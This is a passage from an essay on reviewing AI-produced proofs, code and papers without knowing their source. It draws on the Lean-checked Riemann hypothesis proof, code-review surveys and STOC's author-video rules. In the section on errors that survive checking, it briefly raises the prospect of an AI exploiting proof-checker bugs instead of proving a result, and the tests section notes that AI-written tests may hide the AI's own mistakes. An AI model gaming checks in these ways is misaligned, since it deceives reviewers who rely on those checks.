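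A log of who wrote each line does not show whether anyone checked it. For the refund function, the log would show that the assistant added the 90-day limit and that the developer left it unchanged. The entry would look the same whether she had confirmed the limit with the shop's lawyers or scrolled past it.

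## Can reviewers do their job without knowing the source?

Reviewers often can't tell which parts of the work an AI produced, so they could use source-blind review, which holds every part to the same standard of evidence and requires a person who can explain it. Many software projects already have similar rules. Of the 281 AI policies that Hora and colleagues classified, 67.3 percent require people to stay closely involved, for example by reviewing, understanding and testing what the AI wrote, and 43.4 percent hold the contributor accountable for it. Source-blind review works best for mathematical proofs that a computer can check in full.

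### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can check them. A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even might go like this:

1. By the definition of "even", the first number is 2*k* and the second is 2*m*, for some whole numbers *k* and *m*.
2. Their sum is 2*k* + 2*m*.
3. By the distributive law, this equals 2(*k* + *m*).
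4. By the definition of "even" again, the sum is even.

A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and from results already proved. If step 3 gave the sum as 2*km*, the kernel would reject the proof, no matter how convincing it sounded or who wrote it.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude. The proof has 17 million lines, so nobody could have reviewed it by reading it. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

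The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof is correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) They had confirmed four things:

1. The statement is right. Mathlib already contained the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, and experts had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes this statement, so it existed well before the proof.
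2. The files compile, meaning that Lean can process all of them without errors. Dozens of people tried this.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two programs compared the theorem in Alpöge's files with the one in Mathlib.
4. Every step is valid. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

Sutherland (2026) also reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it contains no hidden assumption. None of these checks required knowing which parts came from Alpöge and which from Claude.

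### Errors that can survive the check

Proof checkers can have bugs, and in 2026 AI models found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, but Breitner had not seen one try this unless asked to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

One of the programs that checked the Riemann proof, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote con-leche under Breitner's close supervision. So Claude helped write both the Riemann proof and one of its checkers, much as one assistant wrote both the refund function and its tests. But Lean's official kernel had checked the proof about con-leche, and checkers by other people in other programming languages also accepted the Riemann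 proof. It mattered that the checkers came from different people, but not who had written the proof.

People also have to check that the statement means what they think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns the equation *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* for powers of 3 and above. The faulty version is that no whole numbers solve the equation. This is false because it doesn't exclude zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because a proof of it will pass the check.

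In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, many with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but someone who heard only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

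### Credit and understanding

The files that established that the Riemann proof is correct could not show how much credit Alpöge and Claude each deserve, and people who agree that it is correct still describe its authorship differently. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulate Alpöge and don't mention Claude, while Breitner calls the proof "AI-written". *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) names both. Alpöge himself wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

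Mathematicians also don't yet understand the proof well. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but the draft of 22 November still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Anthropic staff and Claude have since cut the Lean proof to about 76,000 lines, and the shorter version also passed the checks.

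The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), the institute will not pay until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it.

The proof therefore meets the standard of evidence in source-blind review, but nobody can yet fully explain it. A journal that strictly required both evidence and explanation would have to reject a correct proof of the most famous problem in mathematics. It seems better to accept the theorem as true now and reward the explanation separately. McBurnett reports that the mathematician Terence Tao wants his field to put less emphasis on being first to prove something and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining and refereeing results.

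### Work that no computer can fully check

Most work has no such check because nobody can state precisely everything it should achieve. A database can show that a case cited in a legal brief exists, but not that the argument is persuasive. No program can prove that a paper is important enough to publish or that a news story is fair.

Ordinary code falls somewhere in between. The online shop could try to prove that its refund function never returns more than a customer paid. The attempt would fail and expose the discount mistake. The function treats a 20-euro code as 20 percent off, so a customer who used the code to buy a 60-euro item for 40 euros would get 48 back. The 90-day limit would pass because refusing a refund never pays out too much, but people would still have to decide whether the limit is fair to customers.

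### What reviewers want before they read AI-made code

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) asked reviewers what they require before they spend time on a pull request that an AI mostly wrote. The 239 respondents appear to be the same people as in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, the team's paper on trust. Both papers describe the same recruitment, discard 22 of 261 responses, and report identical figures for respondents' countries and experience. They are best read as two reports on one survey, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

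| Condition | What respondents said |
|---|---|
| Tests | 66.5% want tests or other automatic checks to pass before they start, and 51.0% put off changes to the code's behaviour that come without tests |
| Stated reasons | 56.9% want a clear description or purpose first, and 64.9% put off changes with a vague or generic AI-written description |
| Limited size | 51.0% put off very large changes that aren't split into clear parts |
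| A named owner | 41.8% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code |
| A responsive contributor | 33.9% put off changes by people who haven't answered earlier review comments |

A project could also apply all of these conditions to code written by people, but only 19.2 percent of respondents said they use the same entry criteria no matter who wrote the code.

Respondents also said how readily they would accept various changes without further explanation once the automatic checks had passed. The gap was largest for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), which 52.3 percent were likely to accept from a person and 19.7 percent from an AI. For security-sensitive code, the figures were 8.4 and 5.4 percent, and 78.2 percent of respondents gave the same answer for both. So reviewers come closest to ignoring the source when mistakes would be most serious, because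 they want an explanation from everyone. The survey may exaggerate the gaps, since the questions about people's code always came first and those about AI code put more emphasis on explanations.

If reviewers treated all code alike, they would probably have to spend more effort checking code written by people. In their paper on trust, Rahman and colleagues found that 52.6 percent of respondents check complicated logic in a person's pull request partly by trusting the author's reasoning. Only 15.0 percent said they trust an AI's output if the tests pass. Reviewers who don't know the source can't rely on trust in the author, because the name on a pull request doesn't show whose reasoning produced the code.

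### What an AI's tests of its own code can show

If the reviewer agrees that a test expects the right answer, it doesn't matter who wrote it. But an AI that misunderstood the task may choose examples that avoid the problem, or copy its mistake into the expected answer. One respondent had stopped just skimming new tests because AI can write many that look thorough but miss important cases.

An invented example shows how much it can matter who wrote the tests. Of 100 functions, 20 contain a mistake, and the correct ones always pass their tests. An independent programmer's tests catch 14 of the 20 mistakes, so 86 functions pass and 6 of those (7 percent) are wrong. Tests by the AI that wrote the functions catch only 6 mistakes, so 94 functions pass and 14 of those (15 percent) are wrong. Passing the AI's tests is still some evidence that a function is correct, because it lowers the chance of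 a mistake from 20 percent to 15 percent, but it is much weaker evidence than passing the independent programmer's tests.

A reviewer can find weak tests without knowing who wrote them. She can deliberately break the code and see whether any test fails, or ask for a test that failed before a repair and passes after it. She can also add her own example. Trying the refund function on an order with a fixed-sum discount code would expose the developer's mistake, even if she assumed that an AI had written every line. But she would have to know that the shop has such codes and think to try one.

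### STOC's test of understanding

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying to test whether authors understand their papers. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI now makes it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. The organisers therefore adopted several experimental rules for the 2027 conference:

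- Nobody can be an author of more than five submissions.
- The authors' names are visible to reviewers, partly because authors should be willing to stand behind their work.
- All submissions are public. This also lets reviewers give papers to an AI without breaching confidentiality.
- Each paper needs a video in which an author explains it.

Authors and reviewers may both use AI. STOC requires authors to disclose substantial use, so its review isn't fully blind to the source, but acceptance doesn't depend on whether a person wrote the paper.

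STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for a 20- to 30-minute video talk on the problem, the results, the main ideas of the proofs and the difficulties. At least one author must appear on screen and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch it, and they still judge mainly the paper. But they may reject a paper because its talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits.

### Whether a fluent explanation proves understanding

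A good video is only moderate evidence that its presenter understands the paper. STOC allows authors to use AI to prepare the slides and organise the talk, but says the talk should reflect the authors' own understanding. An author could still memorise a script written by AI and re-record the talk until it sounded natural. The organisers worry about speakers who can't answer basic questions, but a video doesn't test this because the presenter doesn't have to answer any.

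The test can also fail people who understand their work. A nervous author, or one who speaks little English, might give a poor talk about a proof they found alone.

Unexpected questions are a better test. Take the false claim from earlier that *n*² + *n* + 41 is always prime. An author could memorise that it fails at *n* = 40. A questioner could then ask what happens if 17 replaces 41. Someone who understands the counterexample can see that for any whole number *c* above 1, setting *n* = *c* − 1 gives

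(*c* − 1)² + (*c* − 1) + *c* = *c*²,

which is never prime. With 17, the formula therefore fails at *n* = 16, where it gives 289, or 17 × 17. Someone who had only memorised the original example would have to start again.

An author can use AI to pass this test too, by answering from home with a chatbot open on another screen. That is much harder in the same room as the questioner. An author could also practise beforehand with questions from an AI, but this isn't really cheating, because someone who practises until they can answer new questions understands the paper. As with the proposal to question job candidates about their papers, good answers still wouldn't show who had the original idea.

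Code reviewers run similar tests informally. Rahman and colleagues argue that a fluent description no longer shows that a contributor understands the code, because AI can easily write one. When judging a newcomer's AI-made pull request, 82.4 percent of respondents gave a lot of weight to a professional response to initial feedback, while only 23.4 percent gave a lot of weight to an active GitHub profile. But contributors can pass a reviewer's comments to an AI and paste back its replies, so written answers may soon be no better than descriptions as evidence of understanding.

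### Who pays for the extra checking

These tests take up reviewers' time, which is already scarce. STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years, despite the limit of five per author. Watching every video once would take 555 to 833 hours, or about six to eight hours for each of the 99 committee members. If three people watched each video, the total would triple, although outside reviewers could do some of the watching. Live questioning would take even longer, because someone would have to prepare the questions and arrange a meeting.

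Authors also have to do more. In *The STOC Video*, Huiberts (2026) describes spending half a week on a video about a paper from the 2026 conference. That video was unusually polished, and STOC doesn't require polish for 2027, but a group with five papers still has to record five talks in the two weeks after the submission deadline.

In software projects, much of the burden falls on newcomers. If respondents suspected that a newcomer had submitted AI-made code and might not stay to deal with it, 55.6 percent would require the newcomer to demonstrate understanding of the code before reviewing it. A third would demand higher quality than from established contributors. Only 12.6 percent would close a pull request that looked like unedited AI output, so most newcomers would still have a chance of getting a review.

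A uniform rule would be fairer, because established contributors also submit AI code they don't understand. It would still be harder on newcomers, who don't know a project's habits and have no colleagues there to ask. Projects could help by telling them exactly what is missing and letting them resubmit.

### When the source still matters

A reviewer loses little by not knowing the source if she can check everything important. Lean checks every step of a proof, so knowing which steps were more likely to be wrong wouldn't help. A lawyer who looks up all 27 citations in a brief doesn't need to know which ones came from a chatbot.

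Most reviewers have to choose where to look, however, and knowing the source could help if AI and human errors differ. One respondent asks contributors what the AI generated and what they edited by hand because it "helps me decide where to focus the review". Rahman and colleagues therefore want projects to record which parts came from an AI, what a person revised and tested, which assumptions remain open, and who will maintain the code. A project could ask for this record and still hold every part to the same standard.

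Provenance also shows whether two pieces of evidence, such as a function and its tests or two peer reviews, came from the same AI. A reviewer who checks each one separately could find both convincing without realising they share a source.

Records can also help after approval. Suppose the assistant wrote 60 of the online shop's 400 functions, and the shop later learns that it often rounds taxes wrongly. The staff could use a reliable record to find those 60 and recheck them first. Otherwise, they would have to search all 400 for the mistake.
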